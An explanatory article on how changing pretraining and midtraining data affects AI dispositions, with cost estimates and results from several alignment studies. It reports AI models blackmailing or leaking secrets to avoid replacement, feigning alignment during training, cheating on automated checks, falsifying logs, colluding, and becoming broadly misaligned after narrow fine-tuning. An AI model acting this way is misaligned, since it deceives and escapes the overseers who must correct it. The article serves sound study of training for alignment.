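Variation between seeds would have to be very large to produce the first gap by chance. The team also has an accidental replication, a model separately pretrained on filtered text plus the documents about well-behaved AI, which chose the misaligned option 4% of the time. With only one seed, the third gap could easily be luck. So could the drop from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning in the model trained on the good documents throughout, where Tice and colleagues say they could not measure natural variation.

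Bad runs are another risk. Two of the 50 PolyPythias runs (4%) were outliers, and both were among the ten runs at the largest size (20%). An experiment with four single-seed arms has a 15% chance of including at least one bad run at the 4% rate, and a 59% chance at the 20% rate. The team would usually notice a loss spike, but not a subtler difference like those found in the BERT models.

Two seeds per arm are better than one but still few for an ordinary statistical test. The table shows the smallest observed gap between two arms, in units of the measured σ, that would be significant at the 5% level in a standard t-test.

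| Seeds per arm | Runs for a control and one arm | Cost at 6.9B | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $219,000 | 4.3σ |
| 3 | 6 | $329,000 | 2.3σ |
| 5 | 10 | $548,000 | 1.5σ |
| 10 | 20 | $1.1 million | 0.9σ |

The third seed is the best value because it raises the cost by half and nearly halves the gap. Repeating only the control is cheaper. Two extra baseline runs would have cost Tice and colleagues about $110,000 and given them a rough σ for judging every arm, assuming the altered models vary about as much as the baseline. Running each of the four main arms three times would have cost an extra $438,000.

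Post-training seeds cannot replace pretraining seeds. In the 3B stage, the Manifund design produces eight finished models for each method and fork, but they come from two pretraining runs, so the sample size for a question about pretraining is two.

Repeated runs are possible at 7 billion parameters, though. PolyPythias mentions a team that trained ten copies of a model shaped like Llama 2 7B on 210 billion tokens each, but did not release the checkpoints. By the rule of thumb, all ten runs would take 88,000 H100-hours, or about $240,000. Public checkpoints from such a set of runs would let alignment researchers measure σ without paying for the training themselves.

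### Who supplies the compute

Most published alignment ablations at this scale ran on public supercomputers. Tice and colleagues used Isambard, with further support from Cambridge Inference and a private donor. Minder and colleagues used the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's Alps, through the Swiss AI Initiative and a grant from the ETH Domain, Switzerland's federal technical universities and research institutes. The company Stability AI donated the compute for PolyPythias.

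Isambard has about 5,000 GH200 chips, according to Geodesic Research, which produced the Tice study. The full 22.4-run design at 6.9 billion parameters would occupy the whole machine for less than four days. At 70 billion parameters, the same design would take four and a half years, assuming the 8.8 million GPU-hours per run that the Apertus team considered realistic.

Governments also give compute to particular groups. Geodesic Research reported about $500,000 worth of H100 time from the UK government's AI Security Institute for the first quarter of 2026. At $2.74 per H100-hour, that pays for training nine 6.9B models, enough to run a four-arm experiment twice. Geodesic reported this in a request for $450,000 of bridge funding for salaries, saying its bottleneck was staff. It has since announced a compute partnership with the institute and a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient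 Giving, subject to final arrangements, and plans to acquire another cluster.

That abundance is recent, since the compute budget had limited the team's first pretraining study to simple models. More recently, Kyle O'Brien, a co-author of that study, has said that Anthropic's Fable model helps him run and monitor training jobs, but that its safeguards flag requests to analyse GPU efficiency. Teams use this analysis to raise utilisation and lower the cost of every arm. He did not yet know how much falling back to a weaker model would hurt.

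The big laboratories have far more compute than any of these sources, but outsiders cannot apply for time on it as they can on Isambard. Geodesic Research works around this by taking advice from researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and designing experiments the laboratories could repeat. Advisers told it that laboratories can adopt a change to midtraining more easily than one that requires training from scratch. The group says it is now moving away from full pretraining runs, partly for that reason and partly because starting from other developers' models lets it work with larger models. It mostly uses Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token.

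## What experiments that changed pretraining data have found about dispositions

The main finding of Tice and colleagues is that adding text about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining data changed a model's answers far more than removing text about AI did. It is much less certain that those answers reveal a disposition, or that the effect would survive the post-training that companies use.

### How the team changed the data

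The team's blocklist removed any document that mentioned an AI company such as OpenAI, a fictional villain such as Skynet, or a term such as "large language models". It also removed documents that combined a word for an intelligent non-human thing, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "kills" or "manipulates". The team tuned the list on 529 documents it had labelled by hand, 230 of which showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people. The list had to catch all 230 while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. The final version flagged 7.9% of the midtraining text.

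A keyword list built to miss nothing relevant also removes a lot of harmless text. "Machine learning" and "neural networks" were among its most frequent triggers, and it caught a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. The filtered arm therefore tests the effect of removing nearly everything about AI, plus a fair amount of text about robots, software and government, so it doesn't isolate the effect of stories about evil machines.

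Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 test questions based on AI safety blogs, essays, podcasts and the forecast *AI 2027*. For each question, other language models then wrote about 2,800 synthetic documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The roughly 15 million documents, 11 billion tokens in all, included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries. Each was meant to explain why the AI rejected the alternative, so even the documents about misaligned AIs describe the aligned action.

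Claude wrote another 1,503 questions from a textbook on AI safety. The team made no training documents for these questions, so they test whether a model has learned anything beyond the specific situations in its training text.

### Results before post-training

The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
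|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents helped almost as much on the textbook questions (a 34-point drop) as on the others (a 36-point drop). The bad documents had a small effect on the questions they matched and none on the rest.

The team asked each two-option question with the options in both orders, so a model that didn't understand the scenarios, or always picked the first option, would score 50%. The ordinary model's 45% is close to that, and this model also had the strongest habit of favouring one position, so its score does not mean that it was inclined to misbehave nearly half the time. The 51% is also about what guessing would produce on average. Only a score far from 50% shows that a model is reliably telling the two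 options apart, and the clearest case among these four models is the one at 9%.

The content of the added documents mattered, although this result could also suggest that they only familiarised the model with this kind of scenario and that it then relied on some general sense of decency. When the team added the bad documents only near the end of base-model training, misaligned choices rose to between 67% and 74%. A model that had only become better at reading the questions would not have made more misaligned choices. The models applied third-person accounts of what AI systems do to a question about what they themselves would do.

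It is less clear how far the lesson extends. The textbook questions had no matching documents, but the same model wrote them in the same two-option format about the same worries, such as deception, power-seeking and resisting correction. The team also tried adding public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both did much worse than the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues say the main reason may be that the targeted documents resemble the test. They also point out that novels are mostly plot and scenery, so a token of fiction contains much less about how an AI should act.

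Personality tests also suggest a fairly narrow effect. On about 8,000 multiple-choice questions, the good documents lowered the base model's scores for psychopathy and for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people. Its scores on the five standard personality traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness, hardly changed.

### Results after post-training

The team then gave all four models Olmo 3's post-training without the reinforcement learning. They trained the models on 2.15 million example conversations, then did preference training on about 270,000 pairs of answers. The table covers the questions with matching documents and includes three publicly available models that the team ran through the same test. For the last column, the team instructed each model to be a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

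| Model | No such instruction | Told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 27% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 13% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 19% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 17% | 8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 15% | 13% |

The good documents still helped after post-training, but the gap to the ordinary model shrank from 36 points to about 25 or less. Post-training even made the best model slightly worse when it had no special instruction, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between Olmo's safety data, which is mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, and their questions, which are about AI systems that deceive people or escape control.

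Oddly, the model in the third row, which was trained on 5.5 billion tokens about misbehaving AI, behaved better than both the ordinary model and the filtered one. The same ordering holds on the textbook questions. Some of the improvement came before post-training, as the model's misaligned choices fell sharply in roughly the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, while the proportion of bad documents in its training data stayed the same. The team is not confident in any explanation and found no obvious mistake in its setup.

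One possible explanation comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study that trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. Base models trained on more toxic text wrote more toxic output, but they also represented toxicity as a direction in their internal activity that was less tangled up with other concepts. This made toxicity easier to remove. Shifting the models' internal activity away from that direction as they wrote gave a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability in the models trained on toxic data.

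By analogy, a model that has read a lot about AI systems misbehaving might have a clear concept of that misbehavior, which post-training could then counteract. The analogy is loose, since Li and colleagues measured rude text and suppressed it with a different method. It also doesn't explain why timing matters. Models that received the bad documents only late in base-model training were still at about 45% after post-training, compared with 35% for the ordinary model.

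Chance is another possible explanation. The gap between the ordinary model and the one trained on bad documents is about 13 points in the last column. If scores had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, that gap would be only two standard deviations of the difference between two runs, and nobody has measured the variation across seeds on this test. For the same reason, the filtered model's six-point advantage after post-training is very weak evidence that filtering helped.

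### What the main result does not establish

The results for the three public models weaken the case that developers need to change their pretraining data, because a 7B model trained on an ordinary corpus can evidently still choose the right answers. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 were trained without special documents about good AI systems, and their data presumably included plenty of science fiction. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, they still did about as well as the best of the four experimental models. Olmo 2 did slightly better, with 8% compared with 9% on the matched questions and 4% compared with 7% on the textbook ones (lower is better).

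The comparison is confounded, because Olmo 3's much longer training and its reinforcement learning could account for its score. But it still means the experiment's 34% baseline is a poor guide to what a competent developer would get from unaltered data. The 25-point benefit may be largely limited to models with weak post-training.

Tice and colleagues argue that a good alignment prior could be worth having even when post-training alone reaches the same score. A capable model that starts post-training with bad goals might work out that it is in training and feign good behaviour to keep those goals. A model that starts close to the intended values would have less reason to do this. Their experiment doesn't test this argument, which concerns models much more capable than theirs.

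Models can also easily tell which answers the test counts as misaligned. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The team takes this as validation because it shows that the labels are right, but it also shows that a model can recognize both kinds of answer and give either on request. The test measures which answer a model associates with being an AI, and choosing the aligned one has no downside for the model. Real misconduct would occur during a long task, where dishonesty is useful and nobody has listed the alternatives.

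Fine-tuning can easily undo the good behaviour. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. A further experiment fine-tuned all four models on subtly harmful medical advice, on risky financial advice and on reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none of the four kinds of pretraining gave consistent protection. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model pretrained with the good documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned models also scored much worse on the multiple-choice test, which is the best evidence that the test measures something real.

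*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied a related question in a small artificial world where researchers control all the training data. It varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second variant, aligned the model on the first variant only, and measured how far misalignment spread from one task to others. The pretraining mix made little difference with an easy task. With a hard task, the spread relative to the model's misalignment on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37 as the share of second-variant data grew. So pretraining may affect how far misalignment from fine-tuning spreads, at least in a toy setting. The paper calls the same experiment in natural language computationally prohibitive at the scale needed for statistically meaningful results. Training a control and one altered model at 6.9 billion parameters, with three seeds each,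 would be out of reach for most university groups but not for a company.

Ordinary fine-tuning was less damaging. The team trained its post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and their rates of misaligned answers stayed about the same. An earlier public version of the study had reported that this kind of training largely undid the gains of post-training in the ordinary model. The synthetic data and several other details changed between the two versions, so neither is a replication of the other, but because the result also changed, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

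### Filtering works better on knowledge

Several teams have filtered pretraining data to stop models from learning dangerous facts, rather than to change their dispositions. The results are easier to interpret, because knowledge of a fact is easier to test for than a disposition.

For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained pairs of models, one on ordinary data and one on data without documents that a classifier had marked as useful for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool to keep the amount of text equal without repeating documents. Anthropic describes the models' size only as "medium".

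Filtering the pretraining data lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over chance. This effect is modest, and even the unfiltered model knew little of the subject. Scores on tests of general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document worked best on a set of artificial examples. But when the team used this method to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute, the filtered model's weapons knowledge unexpectedly rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial examples. A filter's score on labelled samples therefore can't replace training a model on the filtered data, which is one reason these experiments need so much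 compute.

*Deep Ignorance* had the clearest success at 6.9 billion parameters. It used a blocklist of terms from biology papers relevant to biological weapons to remove 8.4% of pretraining documents. The resulting models scored at about chance on questions where they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their general ability did not measurably suffer.

The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. An attacker who has a model's weights can usually defeat safeguards added in post-training within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Each attack on the filtered models took two H200s about 17 hours, which is still a modest amount of compute for a funded researcher. The filtered models could still use the dangerous information when someone included it in the prompt.

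Besides filtering out documents, the same team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with false information, hoping that a model trained on them would learn the wrong facts. Adding the false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on a multiple-choice test. Synthetic documents about AI could have the same effect, which may be why it is hard to tell what a model has absorbed from them.

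In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, because an otherwise harmless document can contain a dangerous sentence. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When a classifier marked a token as medical, they replaced it with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

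They measured the result as a compute slowdown. For each filtered model, they worked out how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model ÷ compute an ordinary model needs for the same loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold for token filtering and 30-fold for document filtering. Training a 1.8B model at the Chinchilla ratio takes about 390 H100-hours, by the rule of thumb of 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour. The token-filtered model had therefore learned about as much medicine as an ordinary model would in a little over three minutes on one H100. It scored around chance on two medical exams and kept its scores in other subjects.

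The slowdown also grew steadily with model size, for both kinds of filtering, so a cheap run would have understated the benefit.

### Why dispositions may be different

Filtering out toxic or harmful text has given less encouraging results. *Deep Ignorance* reviewed two studies of models with fewer than two billion parameters, one by Li and colleagues and the other *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). *Safety Pretraining* rated web text for harmfulness by taking the higher of two classifiers' scores, then used the ratings to filter and rework the corpus. In both studies, models trained on filtered data and then trained to refuse harmful requests were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. *Deep Ignorance* also attacked the *Safety Pretraining* models directly and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning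 and were vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour.

To reconcile this with its own success, *Deep Ignorance* proposes that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Knowledge of how a virus spreads is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model trained without them is likely to lack it. Rudeness doesn't depend on rare facts, so a model can piece it together from ordinary language, and a model that has never seen rude text may be worse at recognising what it should avoid.

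In later work, Rathi and Radford worried that a model with no medical knowledge would be harder to train to refuse medical questions, but it was easier. Lacking knowledge therefore does not always hinder good behaviour, at least when that behaviour is declining to answer. The filtered model of Tice and colleagues also improved on a measure of disposition, but post-training then removed much of the difference.

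The proposal still fits the overall pattern better than the alternatives do. In the main study, adding either kind of document worked better than removing text, as measured after post-training. Both kinds describe a choice an AI faces and the reasons on each side, while the filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in such situations. If seeing both sides of the choice is what helps, then whether the documents show aligned or misaligned AI is only part of what matters, and a corpus with no mention of misaligned AI is a poor goal.

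Some researchers object to filtering on similar grounds. The filter removes most of the text that could teach a model which AI actions count as bad. A model that has never read about cheating on its training tasks might cheat less at first. But if training rewards cheating anyway, the model has less context for recognising it as misconduct and might draw worse lessons from it. Tice and colleagues don't recommend filtering for this purpose. They also worry that it would leave a model too poorly informed about the risks of AI to be of much use to people researching them.

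### Characters from pretraining

In the persona selection account of Marks and colleagues, a model learns a cast of characters in pretraining, and post-training picks the Assistant from among them. The account predicts that training on a given prompt and reply will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply.

The rule explains emergent misalignment, since someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code without being asked is probably malicious in other ways. It also explains why the effect goes away when the prompt asks for insecure code, because the model is then just following instructions. The rule also covers an earlier finding close to the experiment of Tice and colleagues. Researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then responded in German when told that it was Pangolin, though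 it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

Evidence from model internals also supports this account. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Bad fine-tuning seems to bring out a type of character that the model had already learned.

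The results with good documents are what the account predicts. So is the filtered model's behaviour on the personality tests, where its answers stayed close to random, as one would expect of a model with no particular idea of what an AI is like. Marks and colleagues cite the study in support, as showing that descriptions of benign AI lead to more benign behaviour after post-training, which is right, and that descriptions of malign AI lead to more malign behaviour, which is true only of the models that received the bad documents late. The model that read them throughout pretraining, the obvious test of the idea, came out better than the baseline.

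The emergent misalignment result looks like trouble for the account too, because a model steeped in good AI characters should resist becoming a bad one. Whether it really is trouble depends on the numbers. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of their view in which fine-tuning works like updating on evidence:

odds after training = odds before training × how much better the evidence fits one character than the other

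As a rough illustration, suppose the base models' answers give the starting odds of a misaligned character. The odds are 45 to 55 for the ordinary model and 9 to 91 for the one trained on good documents, which is about eight times lower. A training example that is twice as likely to come from a misaligned character as from an aligned one doubles the odds, so three such examples cancel the advantage. Thousands of examples of bad advice would outweigh it many times over, as they did in the experiment.

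The advantage from pretraining probably survived 2.15 million conversations of ordinary post-training because hardly any of them were relevant. Well under a tenth were safety examples, and those mostly concerned users with harmful requests, which have little to do with whether an AI would resist being shut down. If so, the effect of pretraining should shrink a great deal when post-training addresses the same situations directly. Tice and colleagues did not test this, though it would have taken far less compute than another pretraining run.

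Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier reinforcement learning could give a model goals that don't come from any character, as happens in game-playing programs that learn from scratch. Their unmeasured impression is that the account did not become less useful during 2025, when companies substantially scaled up post-training. The main study used no reinforcement learning, so it examined the account under the conditions most favourable to it.

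Some critics of this approach raise a problem that more compute would not solve. A story in which an AI behaves well fits both a trustworthy AI and one that is biding its time. If the training text never distinguishes the two, it won't push a model toward one over the other. Defenders reply that the text can distinguish them through long accounts of AI systems that had years of chances to betray people and never did, because patience eventually stops being a plausible explanation. The experiments so far cannot settle the disagreement, since a 6.9B model cannot carry out a patient deception.

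## Adding the data late in training instead of retraining

Instead of retraining from random weights, a researcher can add text to a model's training data by taking a finished or nearly finished base model and training it on the new documents for a small fraction of the tokens it has already seen. For a 7B model, this cuts the compute for each experimental arm by about 99%. It is much less clear whether the resulting model behaves as it would have if it had been trained on the documents from the start.

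The new documents can go into midtraining or into a short stretch of continued pretraining after it. Many researchers call both midtraining, and Anthropic calls continued pretraining on synthetic documents "synthetic document fine-tuning". Neither method works for experiments that remove text from the training data.

### What late insertion saves

Tice and colleagues continued pretraining a finished 6.9B base model on another 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic documents and half repeated from midtraining. Repeating old data is a common way to stop a model from forgetting what it learned earlier.

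A full run used 550 billion tokens and about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 36 GPU-hours per billion tokens. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, the extra stage therefore cost about $100, compared with $54,800 for a full run. The extra stage probably cost somewhat more than this estimate, because the later stages used longer sequences, which need more arithmetic per token.

At this price, post-training costs more than training on the new data. Supervised fine-tuning alone used about 4 billion tokens, which would take roughly 145 GPU-hours and cost $400 at the same speed. An arm with continued pretraining and fine-tuning costs about $500, so a team could train around 100 of them for the price of one full run. An arm that changes midtraining has to repeat that stage's 50 billion tokens, which takes about 1,800 GPU-hours and costs $5,000.

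The models that received the synthetic text only late in training also needed just 500 million tokens of it, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that received it throughout. This difference matters because generating the text can take more compute than training on it, as it did for Minder and colleagues.

The saving is larger for bigger models, because the extra stage does not have to grow with the original run. Using the rule of thumb of 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour, training a 70B model on a billion tokens takes 420 H100-hours and costs about $1,150. The main pretraining run for Apertus 70B cost $16.4 million.

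### Evidence that late documents work

After post-training, and without any special instruction, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 35% of the time. The rate was 13.2% for the model that received good documents throughout pretraining and 15.2% for the model that received them only in continued pretraining. Adding the documents late achieved about nine tenths of the improvement from including them throughout. Each figure comes from a single seed, so the two-point difference between early and late could easily be luck.

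In the base models, the later Tice and colleagues added the documents, the more the answers changed, whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour. After post-training, adding the documents late no longer had a larger effect.

Late insertion also reduced general ability less than including the documents throughout training did, though not on every test. The two late models averaged 47% on the seven capability benchmarks, compared with 49% for the ordinary model and 45% for the model trained on the documents throughout. On general knowledge, however, the late models dropped from 53% to 47%, while the model with documents throughout scored 51%.

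The questions in this comparison closely resembled the documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested models in situations much further from their training text. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. The team trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a spec and explain the reasons for it, then on example conversations that follow it. They reasoned that a set of examples usually fits several principles, and the model can learn from the documents which one is meant.

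In one demonstration, two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model were trained on documents that explained the same cheese preferences in different ways. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on the preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

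In the more serious test, the model acts as a company's email agent. It learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and it can take harmful steps to prevent this, such as leaking company secrets. The documents and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone reduced the rates as much. Fine-tuning alone on examples that included written-out reasoning left them at 48% and 14%.

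The documents totaled only 41 million tokens. One pass over them with a 32B model takes about 8 GPU-hours and costs $22, and writing them probably cost more. Because the training was cheap, Li and colleagues could repeat it with four seeds, which none of the pretraining studies of dispositions did. Those seeds vary only the late training, though, since every run starts from the same pretrained model.

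The documents may help largely by reducing how much fine-tuning data a model needs. Models trained on them did as well as the others with 10 to 60 times less. With 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B nearly stopped misbehaving even without the documents. Li and colleagues say their method might therefore add little to heavy reasoning training, but the test was too easy with that much data to tell.

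Anthropic has used the same approach on Claude. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of Claude's intended character. The models' rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Even 14 million tokens of stories alone significantly improved the models' behavior in similar scenarios.

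Kutasov and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement, but they tested this on a model the size of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line, using training tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The later training therefore encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. They do not claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

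The trained models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The documents had evidently taught the models about a character called Claude without fully getting them to identify as Claude. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports better alignment, but it changed other parts of the training too, so the improvement can't be attributed to the documents alone.

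### Where an early start made a difference

Minder and colleagues made the best-controlled comparison of early and late insertion. They trained one model on their first-person reflections from the start of pretraining, and another on the same reflections only in midtraining. Both models trained on the same set of tokens, so a difference in the amount of data can't explain the results.

They tested the models by asking which of four actions complies with their own constitution, a list of 35 articles on matters such as honesty and harm. They also tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and has to decide whether to report them. The table shows how much better the early model did than the late one.

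| Test | 1.7B model, 100B tokens | 3B model, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in moral dilemmas | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Following the constitution, hard questions | about 7 points | 14 points |
| Following the constitution, all questions | some advantage | similar advantage |
| Resisting jailbreaks | none | none |

Adding the reflections late in training did not help on the moral dilemmas. At 3 billion parameters, the early model beat the ordinary model, which had seen no reflections, by 18 points and the late model by about as much. The two models that had reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice as their top values, while all the others, including the late one, favoured learning and creativity.

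Late insertion worked as well as early insertion, or slightly better, against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful. This may be because the late model had seen the reflections more recently. Minder and colleagues think this resistance is shallow, because every model lost most of it when they suppressed the internal signal that drives refusals. The early models still kept their lead on values.

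The early models also kept their lead on values after further training. The team trained each finished model on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, which made all of them worse on values and much easier to jailbreak. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples largely prevented the damage in every model.

Part of the late model's weakness might come from learning the reflections separately from the documents, rather than from the timing. In midtraining, it learned to predict only the reflections, with the documents as context. In a smaller experiment, the team included the reflections from the start but didn't train the model to predict the harmful documents around them. That version followed the constitution little better than the ordinary model. The two cases aren't quite the same, though, because the late model had learned the documents earlier.

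Sam and colleagues tested a wider range of starting points for safety data and found that no single one was always best. With ordinary text generation, the models that first saw safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. After further fine-tuning on school maths problems, the 20% start did best.

Adding the tags from the start of pretraining worked best with SafeBeam, a text-generation method that compares ten possible continuations and discards the five after which the model rates a harmful-text tag most likely. This is presumably because a model that saw the tags throughout pretraining learned their meaning more reliably. But against strings of text optimised to break the models' safeguards, models that first saw the tags 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were much more robust with SafeBeam than the model that saw them from the start.

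Starting later also meant using less safety data, but Sam and colleagues argue that timing itself matters because more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since the benefit could peak at a moderate amount of data.

The study also gives little guidance on adding data at the very end of training, since even the 60% start left 240 billion tokens to train on. An arm that branches off there saves only 60% of the compute and would still cost about $5,200.

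### Reinforcement learning on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI had sold. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another trained on 340 million tokens about misbehaving ones, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, but no safety training.

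On Tice and colleagues' own two-option questions, the copy trained on the good documents did best and the copy trained on the bad ones did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the 6.9B models, and all three copies chose the aligned option more often. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

The order did not hold on tests that were less like the documents. OpenAI ran seven chat evaluations on topics such as deception, blackmail and following OpenAI's published rules for its models. The copies trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on five. The copy trained on good documents did better on blackmail, and the copy trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither.

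If descriptions of misbehaving AIs help as much as descriptions of good ones, the models were probably not copying the characters in the stories. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made questions of AI alignment more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behave. In most of the chat tests, alignment also improved during reinforcement learning, and this had a larger effect than the choice of training documents.

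The agent tests measured whether a model secretly breaks rules or cheats on impossible programming tasks by exploiting the automatic checks. Averaged over all these tests, the three copies again did not differ significantly. The copy trained on good documents did best on two tests, about collusion between agents and falsified logs, and worst on one about checking long documents.

Cameron Tice, who led the study that produced the documents, read the results more favourably. He pointed out that the effect on the two-option questions had survived extensive reinforcement learning. The good documents also helped in chat, especially early in that training, and in some of the agent tests that they targeted more directly. He agreed that most of the benefit probably came from making ideas about alignment prominent rather than from giving the model a particular character. He said the team had made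 the documents in about three days to answer a narrow question, and he was confident that better ones would help agents more.

OpenAI said of its negative result that 340 million tokens might be too few and that other kinds of text might work better, such as demonstrations of good behaviour or knowledge of the model's spec. It studied late insertion because developers can try it with less risk and so are more likely to adopt it. But it said that documents added earlier in pretraining might have effects that persist through reinforcement learning. Testing this would require a full run.

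### How easily later training overrides it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how later training changes the effect of documents added late in training. The documents describe an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and a clerk can either follow a charter of fairness rules or hire the cheapest crew. The team trained some models on documents in which clerks follow the charter, and others on documents in which clerks maximise profit.

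All the models then received 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter meant choosing the cheapest crew. They were tested on cases where following the charter meant choosing a more expensive one. One experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model of about 110 billion parameters, and 190 million tokens of documents. The charter-trained version followed the charter 90% of the time, while the profit-trained version chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As in the cheese experiment, the same examples had led to opposite behaviour.

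The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured profit over the charter. The charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change. Opposing examples had a smaller effect on the profit-trained model, which fell from 92% to 46%. When questioned in conversation, the charter-trained model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

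This result is understandable because the 164 examples are the only direct demonstrations of what to do in a conflict. The other 8,028 give no information about which motive should win. It is still a problem for developers, because ordinary post-training data contains mistakes and mixed signals, and a small share of such examples could outweigh a large number of documents.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In another model, the charter documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 points when the team used supervised examples, but only 8 when it used reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter and still hired the cheapest crew.

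Training on the documents also only partly taught the models rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate. The charter had seven rules for choosing a crew, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples depended on only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with charter documents and 19% without them. For a 27B model, the rates were 37% and 26%.

Even unrelated training can later remove the effect of the added data. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand documents written to encourage compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a copy trained on a similar number of chat examples. After both were trained on 5,000 examples of ordinary instructions, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, which are not significantly different.

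These results seem to contradict those of Tice and colleagues, whose effect survived 2.15 million conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they added their documents to a model that had already gone through post-training, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs to a base model. The two studies also differ greatly in scale, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

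### What the disagreement leaves open

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why late documents worked in some and not in others.

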